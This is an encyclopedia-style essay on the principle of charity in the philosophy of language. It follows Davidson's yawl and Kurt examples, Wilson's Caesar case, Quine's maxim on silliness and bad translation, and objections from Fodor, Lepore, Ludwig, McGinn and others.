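# The principle of charity, and when it conflicts with evidence of a speaker's competence

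## What a strange statement can tell a listener

The principle of charity tells a listener who has to choose between several readings of a statement to prefer those on which the speaker is right, or at least reasonable. Philosophers of language, argumentation theorists and critical thinking textbooks all use the name, though not always for the same rule. The principle is in tension with the ordinary inference that someone who says something false about a subject probably knows less about it than the listener had supposed. A listener who always finds a reading on which the speaker is right will never discover that a speaker is ignorant. But taking every odd sentence at face value will make many sensible people look like fools.

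The philosopher Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, used an example from sailing to show how listeners handle strange statements. A ketch sails by, and the listener's companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, with the taller one in front, but the smaller mast stands ahead of the rudder post on a ketch and behind it on a yawl. So the companion's sentence is false if the words have their ordinary shared meaning.

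Perhaps the companion mistook the ketch for a yawl and now has a false belief about the boat. Or perhaps he saw correctly where the small mast stands but uses the word "yawl" a little differently from the listener. Davidson thought the second explanation more plausible if the companion has good eyesight and a clear view. A listener who accepts it reinterprets the statement, giving the words a meaning other than the literal one so that the statement comes out true or sensible. Davidson remarked that people do this off the cuff all the time.

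The example is plausible because people on different parts of the British coast use "yawl" differently. Sailors at Salcombe, in south-west England, race a small wooden dinghy called the Salcombe Yawl, which is a ketch by the usual definition because its small mast is ahead of the rudder post. Elsewhere on the coast, "yawl" is a name for various open working boats that crews launched from beaches, however their masts were arranged. A companion who grew up in one of these places might call a ketch a yawl without being mistaken about the boat.

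### Five explanations

The listener in Davidson's story knows boats and her companion has no reason to lie, so the story leaves out some possible explanations. In general, a listener has five explanations to consider when a statement sounds false.

- The listener is wrong about the world. The boat may have been a yawl all along. Dan Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, a paper on how people guard against misinformation, give an example in which a listener's own beliefs lead him astray. Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne to a dinner party. Andy objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara answers, "Joan has money." Andy has always taken Joan for an underpaid junior academic. The reading that fits his beliefs best is that Joan has some money as opposed to none, which is true of most people and useless as an answer. Barbara meant that Joan can easily afford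 champagne. If Andy reinterprets every surprise until it agrees with what he already thinks, he will miss the news about Joan.

- The speaker meant the words differently. Local usage is only one way for this to happen. The speaker may be joking, exaggerating, using a metaphor or using a technical sense of an everyday word.

- The speaker slipped. A slip is a one-off error in speaking or writing by someone who knows better. The companion knows both words and can tell the boats apart, but the wrong word came out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, ordinary speech is full of ungrammatical constructions, some of which the speakers themselves would acknowledge to be ungrammatical. A slip and an unusual meaning can sound identical on one occasion. They come apart when the next ketch sails past, because a companion who merely slipped will now say "ketch".

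- The speaker is mistaken. He used the words in their ordinary sense and said what he believes, and what he believes is false.

- The speaker is insincere. He may want to deceive, or he may simply not care whether the sentence is true. A broker with a ketch to sell to somebody who wants a yawl has a motive that the companion on the quay lacks. Sperber and colleagues say of one imaginary informant that people can generally trust her on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one herself.

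Philosophers who study testimony, meaning knowledge that people get from the word of others, use a similar list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* includes lies, deception, error and poor, ambiguous or misleading expression among the things a speaker is capable of. All of these come from the speaker. Listeners easily forget their own ignorance, partly because it feels to them exactly like the speaker's.

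More than one explanation can hold at once, and two errors can even cancel out. A companion might swap the words "ketch" and "yawl" and also misjudge where the small mast stands. He would then mistake a ketch for a yawl but call it a "ketch". His statement would be true, so the listener would notice neither error.

### Why meaning and knowledge are one problem

The explanation the listener accepts affects their opinion of the speaker. If the companion uses "yawl" in his own way, the listener has no reason to think him a worse judge of boats. If he was mistaken, the listener has a reason to trust him less the next time he identifies a boat, and perhaps less about sailing in general. A slip should barely change the listener's opinion. If he was insincere, the listener has reason to doubt his honesty but perhaps not his knowledge, since lying convincingly about boats requires knowing something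 about them.

A listener has to work out together what a sentence means and what it shows about the speaker. Davidson described a person's holding a sentence true as "the vector of two forces", the meaning of the sentence and the person's beliefs. The listener observes only the combined result. This is like knowing that two numbers add up to ten and trying to find each one. Any value for one will do, as long as the other makes up the difference.

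Her reasoning about the ketch shows the same dependence. She can conclude that her companion means something unusual by "yawl" only if she assumes that he saw the boat correctly, and she can conclude that he misjudged the boat only if she assumes that he uses the word as she does.

She can ask him where the small mast stands. If he says "ahead of the rudder", he saw the boat correctly but used an odd word for it. If he says "behind it", he probably misjudged the boat. Such a question often settles the matter. It works because she assumes that he means the same things by "ahead", "behind" and "rudder" as she does, so she is still relying on a judgement about meaning, but about words on which they are less likely to differ.

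All of this applies even if the companion is neither a foreigner nor an eccentric. Davidson held that "interpretation is domestic as well as foreign". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that a listener has far more evidence about how her friends talk and what they believe than about strangers, but she uses her evidence in the same way for both.

### Two kinds of competence

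In the yawl example, "competence" can mean two things. Subject competence is how reliably a speaker gets things right on the matter under discussion, here recognizing boats. Linguistic competence is how well a speaker commands the words used. A sailor from Salcombe may be good at recognizing boats but use one word oddly. A visitor who read the definition of "yawl" that morning knows the word well enough, but may still be very bad at telling from the shore where a mast stands.

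A listener who reinterprets a strange statement so that the speaker still knows his subject sometimes has to conclude that he knows the language less well. If she decides that her companion saw the boat correctly, she must also conclude that he does not know what sailors call it, unless he is following a local usage. That may lower her opinion of his seamanship too, because people who spend their lives around boats usually pick up the vocabulary, so knowing the right words is evidence, though imperfect, of knowing the subject.

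Even four-year-olds consider what a speaker knows when deciding whether to accept the speaker's words. *Children Monitor Individuals' Expertise for Word Learning* (Sobel and Corriveau, 2010) tested whether preschoolers would learn new words from people who had shown that they knew how things work. In the first experiment, 24 four-year-olds accepted or rejected people's names for objects according to what those people knew about the objects' causal properties. The second experiment tested 40 four-year-olds and 40 three-year-olds. The four-year-olds accepted names from adults who had correctly predicted hidden properties inside the objects, but not from adults who had correctly predicted non-obvious properties on the outside. The three-year-olds chose at chance level in both cases and were less likely to notice who the expert was.

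Kushnir, Vredenburgh and Schneider (2013), in *Who can help me fix this toy?*, found that preschoolers also distinguish between knowing words and knowing causes when they decide whom to ask for information. Both studies concern children learning from adults, which is a different task from working out what a competent adult meant by a strange sentence, but they show how early the two judgements begin to affect each other.

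A speaker's competence also varies from topic to topic, so a careful listener would judge it separately for each. Sperber and colleagues point out that this takes mental effort, and that people often rely instead on a general impression of how competent, well-meaning and trustworthy somebody is. Such listeners may let one wrong word about a boat lower their opinion of the speaker on unrelated topics.

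How much a strange sentence should change a listener's opinion depends on what she thought before she heard it. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before getting a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. For example, someone with a prior of one in ten for rain may reach a posterior of nineteen in twenty after seeing people in the street shaking out wet umbrellas.

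The listener on the quay has priors of this kind about her companion's eyesight, experience of boats, vocabulary and honesty. If he has sailed for forty years, she starts out thinking that an unusual meaning or a slip of the tongue is much more likely than a mistake about the boat. If he saw the sea for the first time yesterday, she starts out thinking a mistake is more likely. The same five words about the same boat can therefore leave her with quite different posteriors.

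### Three things called charity

Advice to "be charitable" with the companion's sentence could mean any of three things. In *The Paradox of Charity*, Marcin Lewiński warns that conflating different versions of the principle leads to absurdities, such as the conclusion that we can never attribute an unreasonable belief to someone who is plainly mistaken.

Davidson argued that charity is necessary for understanding anyone at all, because a listener can't attach meanings to a speaker's words unless she counts him right in most matters. This claim is about a person's statements and beliefs as a whole, so he may still be wrong in any one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on Davidson explains that evidence can always overturn a particular charitable attribution, but that on his account all interpretation presupposes the principle itself. The companion is right that a boat with sails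 is passing on the water in front of them both. With that much agreement, the listener can understand him whether he misjudged the boat or misused the word.

Charity can also mean a working rule for finding out what a speaker meant by a particular sentence. The listener favours readings on which the speaker is right or sensible, because people usually know what is in front of them and talk sensibly about it. The rule gives bad results when those assumptions fail, or when the listener's own beliefs are wrong, as Andy's were about Joan. Evidence about the speaker can outweigh the rule in any given case.

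People who study argument treat charity as a rule of fair debate. Katharina Stevens, in *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, says it requires interpreting an opponent's arguments as offering stronger rather than weaker reasons when the wording and background make that plausible, even if that goes against one's first impression. She applies the word only when the interpreter has to resist an automatic reading. People routinely fill in the unstated steps of each other's arguments without noticing, which she regards as saving mental effort rather than as charity. By the same test, much of the off-the-cuff reinterpretation that Davidson described would not count either.

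Lewiński observes that the debating rule applies only after the two sides already understand each other's language, when one has said something vague, ambiguous or incomplete. Someone who breaks the rule may understand her opponent well enough, but her critics accuse her of being unfair or imprudent, or of wasting a chance to learn something. Stevens adds that the rule strains the listener in a way that the philosophers' principle does not. When two people disagree, neither can rely on her own opinion on the disputed point to interpret the other. Each must also test the other's argument, which conflicts with the effort to improve it. Steelmanning goes further than the debating rule, because it means answering a stronger version of an argument than the one given.

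These three can call for different responses to the same sentence. For example, the companion might say, "You should buy that yawl, because with her sails split between two masts one person can handle her," and then mention that the small mast stands behind the rudder, as on any yawl. Davidson's condition doesn't help the listener decide whether he has the wrong word or the wrong boat, since she understands him perfectly well. His remark about the mast shows that he uses the word as everyone else does. That outweighs the working rule for finding out what he meant, and she should conclude that he mistook a ketch for a yawl. Under the rule of fair debate, she should pass over the error and answer his point about splitting the sails, because it applies equally to a ketch. She may do that and still prefer to have somebody else look the boat over before she buys it.

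## Wilson, Quine and the translator's maxim

Neil Wilson named the principle of charity in 1959, in a paper on metaphysics called *Substances without Substrata*. In it, he tried to do without what philosophers call bare particulars, individuals considered apart from all their properties. Wilson asked what the world would be like if Brutus had all of Caesar's properties and Caesar had all of Brutus's, and answered that it would be exactly as it is. To defend that answer, he needed an account of how the name "Caesar" comes to stand for one man and not another.

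### Charles and his Caesar

Wilson imagined a man called Charles who makes just five assertions containing the name:

1. Caesar conquered Gaul.
2. Caesar crossed the Rubicon.
3. Caesar was killed on the Ides of March.
4. Caesar could not stop using the ablative absolute (a compact Latin construction).
5. Caesar was married to Boadicea.

Boadicea, whom historians now usually call Boudica, was a British queen who led a revolt against the Romans about a century after Caesar died. Siantonas (2023), in a doctoral thesis on interpretation, goes through the investigation Wilson had in mind. The investigator understands every word Charles uses except "Caesar" but knows no Roman history. She examines all the individuals in the universe and finds none who fits all five assertions. One man fits the first four, but a different man married Boadicea.

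Wilson's rule is to take a name as referring to the individual who makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. If Charles's "Caesar" refers to the conqueror of Gaul, four of his five assertions are true. If it refers to Boadicea's husband, only one is true, and if it refers to a soldier who followed his general across the Rubicon, one or two are. By Wilson's rule, then, the name refers to Julius Caesar.

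Under this rule, Charles falsely believes that Julius Caesar was married to Boadicea, so a listener can still find out that he is ignorant. She needs some such rule to find this out, because she can't tell that he is wrong about the man's wife until she knows whom he is talking about.

She could remove even this error by supposing that "Boadicea" is Charles's name for Calpurnia, who really was Caesar's wife. Wilson's set-up excludes this reading, since the investigator already understands the rest of Charles's vocabulary. It would probably fail anyway if she heard more of what Charles says. If he also says that Boadicea led a revolt in Britain, taking her to be Calpurnia makes that statement false. This is why Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, holds that charity has to apply to all the words of a language at once, since a reading that makes the sentences containing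 one word true may make the sentences containing another false.

Counting true statements gives odd results if Charles talks a little longer. Suppose he adds that Caesar was king of the Iceni, had two daughters, left part of his kingdom to Nero and died shortly before the great revolt in Britain. All of this is true of Boadicea's husband, Prasutagus, so five of Charles's statements are now true of Prasutagus and only four are true of Caesar. By Wilson's rule, Charles has been talking about Prasutagus and is wrong about Gaul, the Rubicon, the murder and the grammar. Many listeners would say instead that he has confused two men. Jackman's version of the rule replaces the count with weights, so that a speaker's firmest convictions matter most.

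The count also doesn't depend on how Charles learned his sentences. Siantonas points out that Charles might have memorized eight sentences as a boy, half true and half false, and by luck forgotten most of the false ones. Four true statements out of five would then be poor evidence that he knows much about Rome.

### Translating from nothing

Philosophers noticed Wilson's rule mainly because Willard Van Orman Quine quoted it in a footnote. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) discussed radical translation, the translation of a wholly unknown language without a dictionary, an interpreter or any related language. A rabbit runs past, and a native speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess and tests it by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*,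 she has worked out that "evet" is yes and "york" is no. When an owl appears and she asks "Gavagai?", the man answers "york", as he should if her guess is right. Davidson later adapted the story into what he called radical interpretation, in which the interpreter has to work out a speaker's beliefs as well as his meanings from scratch.

Quine thought a linguist could identify some logical words by the same method. A native expression means "not" if adding it to a short sentence turns assent into dissent, and dissent into assent. An expression that joins two short sentences means "and" if people assent to the whole exactly when they would assent to each part. He specified short sentences because long ones confuse people, and he didn't want a speaker's confusion to count against a good translation.

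Quine used tests of assent and dissent to argue against the idea that some peoples have a "prelogical mentality" and accept contradictions. The French anthropologist Lucien Lévy-Bruhl had proposed this idea and later gave it up. In an earlier essay, Quine imagined a report that some tribe accepts a sentence of the form "q ka bu q", which a lexicographer translates as "q and not q". But if "ka" means "and", anyone who assents to the sentence is prepared to assent to "q" and to "bu q". And if "bu" means "not", anyone who assents to "q" dissents from "bu q". The tribe's acceptance of the sentence is therefore evidence that the lexicographer has mistranslated "ka" or "bu". Perhaps "ka" means "or", and the tribe accepts something trivial.

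A translator can also make people seem consistent too easily. Quine mentions that Bronisław Malinowski avoided attributing contradictions to the islanders he studied by translating the same term differently from one occurrence to the next. Another anthropologist, Edmund Leach, protested, but according to Quine the dispute produced no clear criterion. A translator who may change a word's meaning whenever it leads to a contradiction can make anyone seem consistent, so the consistency is no evidence that the translation is right.

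### Silliness against bad translation

Quine's maxim was that when an assertion is startlingly false on its face, the likely explanation is a hidden difference of language. His often-quoted reason was that "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". For speakers of the same language, he replaced bad translation with "linguistic divergence".

People normally assume that a neighbour means by a word what they mean by it themselves. Quine called this homophonic translation, and he thought that no one could learn a mother tongue without it. But people readily drop it. If someone answers a question with "Yes and no", listeners take him to mean yes in one sense and no in another, rather than to be affirming and denying the same thing. Davidson's listener also drops it when she decides that her companion uses "yawl" in an unusual way.

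The maxim compares the probability of a bad translation with the probability that the speaker is being silly. Siantonas likens it to David Hume's argument about miracles, in which a reader weighs the chance that a miracle happened against the chance that the witnesses are wrong, and accepts whichever is more likely. Suppose that one in a hundred of the linguist's translations is bad enough to make a sensible remark look absurd, and that an ordinary adult says something absurd and means it once in ten thousand sentences. When an absurd sentence turns up in her notes, bad translation is a hundred times as likely as silliness. But if she knows that this informant says absurd things once in every twenty sentences, silliness is five times as likely as bad translation, and she should not revise her dictionary.

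A translator can learn that a speaker is prone to error only from sentences whose translation she has good independent reason to trust. If she blamed her dictionary for every absurdity, she would never find him mistaken, whatever he said. The philosopher Paul Thagard and the psychologist Richard Nisbett later used experiments on bad reasoning to argue that Quine had asked for too much charity.

The probability of a bad translation changes too. A linguist's dictionary is least reliable in her first week, so the maxim helps her most then, and she should rely on it less as her translations improve. For the same reason, it should count for less between neighbours, who differ much less than strangers in how they use words.

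It also matters how many people make the strange statement. Siantonas reads Quine as saying that consistent logical error throughout a whole tribe is extremely unlikely. It is less surprising for one tired man to contradict himself after dinner. The kind of error matters too. Siantonas suggests that a translator should distrust any translation on which people can't tell night from day, or think that joyously dancing children are dead, but not one on which their account of the stars falls short of the standards of a physics journal. Quine never said where the "certain point" lies, but it must lie somewhere between these cases.

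Wilson wants the investigator to choose the reading that makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. Quine asks the translator only to avoid readings that make people absurd, and he allows for any number of ordinary mistakes.

### Save the obvious

In *Philosophy of Logic* (1970) Quine gave translators a shorter instruction, "Save the obvious". They should translate sentences that are obvious to a community into English sentences that are true and, if possible, also obvious. He counted a sentence as obvious if nearly everyone in the community would assent to it without hesitation, for whatever reason. "1 + 1 = 2" is obvious at any time, and "It is raining" is obvious to people standing in the rain. If people standing in the rain won't assent to a sentence, the translator has a reason not to translate it as "It is raining".

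Jackman argues that Quine's maxim, "Save the obvious", is a different principle from Wilson's, though they will often give the same result. Quine's maxim gives little guidance about words that occur only in less obvious beliefs. A translator who maximizes truth, as Wilson's principle requires, may give up an obvious truth to save enough unobvious ones. Charles's remark about Boadicea shows the difference in scope. Nothing about Caesar's marriage is obvious in Quine's sense, so a translator following Quine has no reason to rescue the remark and can conclude that Charles is wrong.

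People can hesitate more or less before they assent, so Parent (2008), in *Quine and Logical Truth*, concludes that obviousness probably comes in degrees, and with it the acceptability of a translation. This suits a maxim about probabilities. We should be more suspicious of a translation on which people deny something they would normally accept at once than of one on which they deny something they would have to think about.

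### Fixing a meaning and finding it

Jackman's main complaint is that Quine changed the subject when he cited Wilson. Wilson wanted to know how words "hook up" to things, and his rule was part of an account of what makes "Caesar" refer to Caesar. On that account, a man is the referent because he satisfies most of the assertions. Quine's maxim, as Jackman reads it, is a common-sense guide for an interpreter trying to find out what words mean.

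Wilson's rule is like the vote count in an election, which settles who has won. Quine's maxim is like an exit poll, which is evidence of who has won and can be wrong even when the poll is good. If the maxim misleads a translator in one case, the translator can look for the reason and keep the maxim. But a single case in which Wilson's rule gives the wrong referent is a counterexample to it.

Saul Kripke argued, for example, that people could still refer to the logician Kurt Gödel by the name "Gödel" even if everything they believed about him were false of him and true of somebody else. Jackman's defence is that speakers have unspoken commitments as well as explicit beliefs, including a commitment to use names as others in their community do, and that these commitments should be counted too.

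Wilson's and Quine's rules admit different evidence about a speaker's competence. Wilson's count depends only on what Charles asserts and what is true, so his schooling, his sobriety and his record on other historical questions have no bearing on it. These facts do matter to Quine's comparison, because they affect how likely Charles is to say something silly.

Siantonas agrees with Jackman that Wilson was concerned with what determines meaning and Quine mostly with how we know it, but calls the distinction a little artificial, since philosophers of language usually care about both. Quine's own views make it harder to draw. He held that several incompatible translations could fit all of a people's behaviour equally well, and that no further fact would make one of them correct. A guide for finding meanings can't then be quite like an exit poll, because in many cases there is no independent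 result to predict. "And" and "not" are different. Quine wrote that once an expression passes his tests for these words, "we can ask no more toward an understanding of it", so the evidence for their meaning comes close to being what their meaning consists in.

### Did Quine allow exceptions?

A maxim about what is likely should have exceptions, and much of what Quine wrote is consistent with this. Bryant, in *Resolving Quine's Conflict*, takes him to mean that a speaker might conceivably accept a contradiction, but that mistranslation is far more likely. Quine wrote in 1951 that "no statement is immune to revision", and his example was a law of logic. If people can revise a logical law, a translator might one day meet people who have done so.

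Quine's other remarks on logic are stricter. In 1960 he called the claim that a people accepts contradictions "absurd under our semantic criteria", and added that better translation would beg the question of prelogicality "if there were a question to beg". By 1970 he was arguing that a logician who tries to deny a law of classical logic "only changes the subject", because the symbol for "not" no longer stands for negation once someone accepts "p and not p". Many readers took this for backsliding, according to *Analyticity, Undeniability, and Truth*. Susan Haack read him as saying that translators should always attribute an apparent conflict in logic to mistranslation.

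Peluce (2016), in *On Quine's Translation Argument*, defends the milder reading, on which translators should avoid illogical translations most of the time. Quine said that "better translation" imposes our logic on people, which suggests that a worse translation is still a translation. Peluce also reports that the philosopher David Rosenthal pressed Quine on the point after a talk in New York in the 1990s, and that Quine reluctantly agreed that evidence strong enough to justify an illogical reading was only "all but impossible". This is a second-hand report of a concession made under pressure, so it is weak evidence on its own. The rest of Peluce's argument itself relies on charity, since it holds that it is kinder to suppose that Quine overstated a conclusion than that he quietly dropped one of his most famous doctrines. Quine may also not have noticed the conflict, a possibility that Peluce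 mentions and sets aside.

The most plausible account is that Quine used two arguments without distinguishing them. He was comparing probabilities when he wrote about silliness, and enough evidence about a speaker can reverse such a comparison. His claims about "and" and "not" relied instead on his tests for what those words mean. A word that fails the test for "not" does not mean "not", however strong the evidence that the speaker is a fool.

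Bryant points out a strange consequence of applying the stricter argument without exception. Someone could privately conclude that a law of classical logic is false but could never tell anyone, because every properly charitable listener would translate the claim into something orthodox. Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, objects that the "changing the subject" argument neglects the social side of meaning. He argues that logicians who dispute these laws really do disagree by normal standards of interpretation.

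The logician Graham Priest holds that some contradictions are true, and has argued that Quine's principle of translation should allow exceptions. He speaks fluent English and uses "not" as other people do when he says that a shop is not open. Anyone who suspects a hidden difference of language can ask him, and he will say that he means exactly what he said and give his reasons. Since there is so much evidence that he understands "not", a difference of language is the less likely explanation, and his listeners should accept that he believes the contradiction, even if they think he is wrong.

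## Davidson's argument that charity is not optional

A translator could ignore Quine's maxim about silliness and bad translation, and the price would be a worse dictionary. Davidson thought that an interpreter who gave up charity altogether would pay much more, because she could not begin to understand anyone. He set out the argument in *Radical Interpretation* (1973) and returned to it in several later papers. It runs roughly like this:

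1. An interpreter who knows nothing of a speaker's language or mind can still observe which sentences he holds true, and in what circumstances.
2. He holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes.
3. She can't find out what his sentences mean without knowing what he believes, and she can't find out what he believes without knowing what his sentences mean.
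4. She therefore has to assume something about his beliefs. She must suppose that they are largely consistent, and that he is largely right about his surroundings.
5. Whatever a fully informed interpreter would have to conclude about a speaker is true of him, so speakers really are largely consistent and largely right.

Few people quarrel with the claim that holding a sentence true depends on both meaning and belief. Critics have attacked all the others.

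### Kurt and the rain

Davidson's example is a man called Kurt who says "Es regnet". Anyone with a little German knows that Kurt has said it is raining. Davidson asked what someone would have to know to understand Kurt, and how she could come to know it starting without any German.

Davidson thought she would have to know a theory of truth for Kurt's language, like those that the logician Alfred Tarski had devised for formal languages. Such a theory contains a limited number of rules about words and how they combine. One rule might be that "der Schnee" refers to snow, and another that "ist weiss" applies to white things. Together they entail that "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Philosophers call a statement of this form a T-sentence. A complete theory would yield a T-sentence for everything Kurt could say, including things he has never said. This counts in its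 favour, because people understand new sentences every day although they have learned only a limited number of words.

Her evidence is that Kurt holds certain sentences true at certain times. She can often tell this before she knows what the sentences mean, as a traveller with no Portuguese can see that one man at a bus stop agrees with another, though she will sometimes be wrong. Siantonas notes that she must start by assuming that people mostly assert things sincerely, and watch for signs that they don't. If Kurt's friends laugh, he may have been joking. If they answer angrily and he repeats the sentence just as angrily, he probably holds it true even if they don't.

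After some weeks she notices that Kurt holds "Es regnet" true when rain is falling near him, and not otherwise. Siantonas adds a case that helps her rule out some rival interpretations. On a cloudy day, a man standing well back from a window sees water running down the glass and says "Es regnet". Kurt, who is beside the window, objects because the water is condensation. So the sentence is probably not about wet glass or grey skies.

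The pattern concerns what Kurt *holds* true, but the T-sentence she wants concerns what *is* true, namely that "Es regnet" is true in Kurt's language if and only if it is raining. The two would differ if Kurt were usually wrong. Suppose that "Es regnet" meant that the sun was shining, and that Kurt always mistook rain for sunshine. He would say "Es regnet" on the same days as before, so she could not detect the difference by observing more wet days. His umbrella would not help her either, since he might think umbrellas were for sunshine. She can get from the pattern to the T-sentence only by assuming that Kurt is usually right about the weather in front of him.

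In *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas describe the general method as holding one factor steady. An interpreter can't observe a speaker's beliefs or meanings directly, so she makes an assumption about what he believes and works out what he means from there. Once she knows what many of his sentences mean, she can go back and ask which of his beliefs are wrong.

### Largely consistent and largely right

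Her assumption has two parts, one of which Davidson called coherence. She supposes that Kurt's beliefs mostly fit together and that he mostly reasons logically, which lets her look for his words for "and" and "not" and for the parts that recur across his sentences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Davidson's philosophy of language, she supposes this because she would have nothing to interpret if she could find no consistency in what he says and does, not because she is guessing how clever he is or being kind to him.

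The other part is correspondence. She supposes that Kurt believes what she would believe in his position, especially about things in plain view. Rain causes her to believe that it is raining, and she takes it to cause the same belief in him. On matters they can't observe as directly, such as the cause of a disease, there are more ways he might reasonably believe something she thinks false.

Sometimes she has to give up a little correspondence for the sake of coherence. Suppose a garden sprinkler sprays Kurt's window. He says "Es regnet", puts on a raincoat and goes out, then sees the sprinkler and takes the coat off, saying "Es regnet nicht". She could make his first remark true by deciding that "Es regnet" covers sprinklers as well as rain, but then his second remark would be false and his taking off the coat would make less sense. It is simpler to say that he made a mistake. As Thorpe (2017)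 explains in *Radical interpretation, scepticism, and the possibility of shared error*, she can treat any one such remark as mistaken, but not most of them. Her whole interpretation rests on having taken such remarks to be true.

She also has to test her theory as a whole. Because snow is white and grass is green, "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, but that isn't what the sentence means. She can't rule out this reading by checking that sentence alone, but she can when Kurt points at a snowdrift and says "Das ist Schnee". If "Schnee" referred to grass, he would be wrong there, and wrong again whenever he talked about skiing.

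Siantonas finds two reasons for charity in Davidson's work that Davidson did not separate. One is that we have no reason to treat something as having beliefs unless it tends to get things right. The other is that each belief depends on others. If someone says that there is milk in the fridge, we take him to be talking about milk and a fridge because we suppose he also believes that there is a fridge in the house and that fridges keep things cold. Without any such beliefs, it would be unclear what he was wrong about if there were no milk.

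### Does anyone start from nothing?

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected, in their book *Holism* (1992), that real people never face evidence as thin as this. A field linguist already knows a good deal about human languages and minds, and a child learning a first language may be born with assumptions about what words are likely to mean. So the fact that people come to understand one another does not prove that anyone could do it from the evidence Davidson allowed. If nobody could, we learn little about meaning from the assumptions such a person would need.

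One reply is that Davidson was asking what could ultimately justify a claim about what someone means, not describing what linguists do. Piers Rawling calls the exercise conceptual and says it does not produce a manual for the field linguist. The linguist's knowledge of human languages came from earlier interpretations, which must themselves have had some support. This reply works well for the linguist but less well for the child, whose inborn assumptions may be correct even if no one ever had evidence for them.

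Lepore and Kirk Ludwig later raised a related objection, which Ludwig summarizes in a reply to commentators on their work. Davidson starts from the claim that language is public, meaning that speakers can in principle understand each other. This could mean that any speaker can interpret any other speaker in any environment, or only that for each speaker, *some* other speaker could interpret him correctly in *some* environment. Davidson needs the stronger claim, but Ludwig thinks the public character of language supports only the weaker one.

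Ludwig also argues that the stronger claim fails on Davidson's own terms. When Kurt says "Es regnet", it is raining, but drops are also hitting the ground, clouds are overhead, and light of a certain kind is reaching his eyes. The interpreter can build a theory on any of these correlations, and the resulting theories will assign different meanings to his words. Davidson accepted some looseness of this kind, comparing rival theories to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same temperatures in different numbers. Ludwig replies that this is possible because numbers have more structure than temperatures. For the comparison to hold, the interpreter's language would need distinctions that Kurt's lacks. But Kurt's language may be as rich as hers. If he too can tell rain from drops hitting the ground, only one of the theories is right about him.

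Ludwig's remedy is to let the interpreter assume more, chiefly that the people she interprets are psychologically like her. She can then expect Kurt to remark on the rain and not on the light reaching his eyes. This change is sensible, but it weakens the claim that charity comes before all evidence. Her expectation that Kurt can see rain is then part of what she knows about human beings. It is extremely well supported, but she could give it up for someone whose eyesight was bad enough.

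### Finding beliefs before meanings

Colin McGinn argued against the claim that an interpreter has to work out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together. An interpreter can see which objects a speaker looks at, picks up and avoids, and from this she can tell what his beliefs are about before she understands a word he says. If a man jumps back from a garden hose, she can say that he has some belief about the hose. She can ascribe this belief, which philosophers call a relational belief, without supposing that anything he thinks about the hose is true.

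Davidson can grant this and reply that it gives her little. Watching the man tells her which object he is concerned with but not what he takes it to be. To conclude that he takes the hose for a snake, she has to assume he believes that snakes are long and thin and that they bite, so she can find him wrong about the hose only by assuming he is right about snakes.

McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, extended the objection to the concepts that people use in their beliefs, and proposed a different order for the interpreter's steps. The interpreter first uses what she knows about Kurt's senses to work out what he is experiencing. She then assumes that he trusts his experience, and only after that does she ascribe beliefs and meanings to him. For example, condensation looks like rain to the man standing back from the window. If he trusts his eyes, he will believe, falsely, that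 it is raining, and that is what he will mean when he says "Es regnet". The interpreter can work this out without assuming that he is right.

Thorpe's answer to this kind of proposal is that an interpreter can observe that a cat is in front of a speaker, but not that there *seems* to him to be a cat there. It is hard to see how she could find this out without already understanding him. This answer is strong when the speaker is a wholly unfamiliar creature, but weaker for human beings, because we know a great deal about human eyes and can judge quite well what someone can make out from across a room.

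McGinn also relies on charity. Siantonas reports that McGinn calls trust in one's own experience "a condition of interpretability". A creature that never believed its senses might exist, but no one could interpret it. So McGinn assumes that speakers respond sensibly to how things look to them, where Davidson assumes that they mostly get things right. The two assumptions lead to the same interpretations when a speaker sees something in good light and at close range, but they differ when the speaker is badly placed.

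McGinn also held that bodily movement is evidence of belief, since a person who walks in a square probably thinks he is going round something square. Reynolds (1993), in *Skeptical hypotheses and 'omniscient' interpreters*, answers with a thought experiment. Aliens raise exact copies of human beings in empty space, stimulating their bodies just as ordinary surroundings would. The copies seem to eat dinner and dodge cars. Judging by their movements, we would say that almost everything they believe is false. Reynolds then imagines trying this life for five minutes after being warned. He would move like a man walking in the rain without believing that there was any rain, so movements and sensations alone don't determine what a person believes. The copies have had no warning, though, so Reynolds needs a further argument that they are not deceived. He argues that if they learned the truth, they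 would go on talking about cars and dinners much as before, and would not think their friends mistaken about whether dinner was ready.

### From assumption to truth

Even if Davidson is right about what an interpreter must assume, that assumption could still be false. Barry Stroud pointed out that an interpreter who interprets Kurt successfully will largely agree with him, but it does not follow that what they agree on is true. Thorpe illustrates the worry with two brains in vats, wired together so that they share one hallucination. Each could understand the other very well, interpreting her as believing that she has hands and that it is a sunny day, even though both would be wrong about nearly everything.

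Davidson seemed to answer this by imagining an omniscient interpreter. She knows everything about the world, including what would cause Kurt to hold any sentence true, and she interprets him using the same method as any other interpreter. She must therefore find that he agrees with her about most things. Since everything she believes is true, most of what he believes is true.

Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton replied that a world containing an omniscient interpreter might be very different from ours, so Kurt might be right about most things there and wrong here. Reynolds repairs the argument by claiming that for any world with speakers in it, there could be another that matches it in every respect relevant to what they believe, but also contains whatever an omniscient interpreter requires. If Kurt is mostly right in that world, then he is mostly right in ours.

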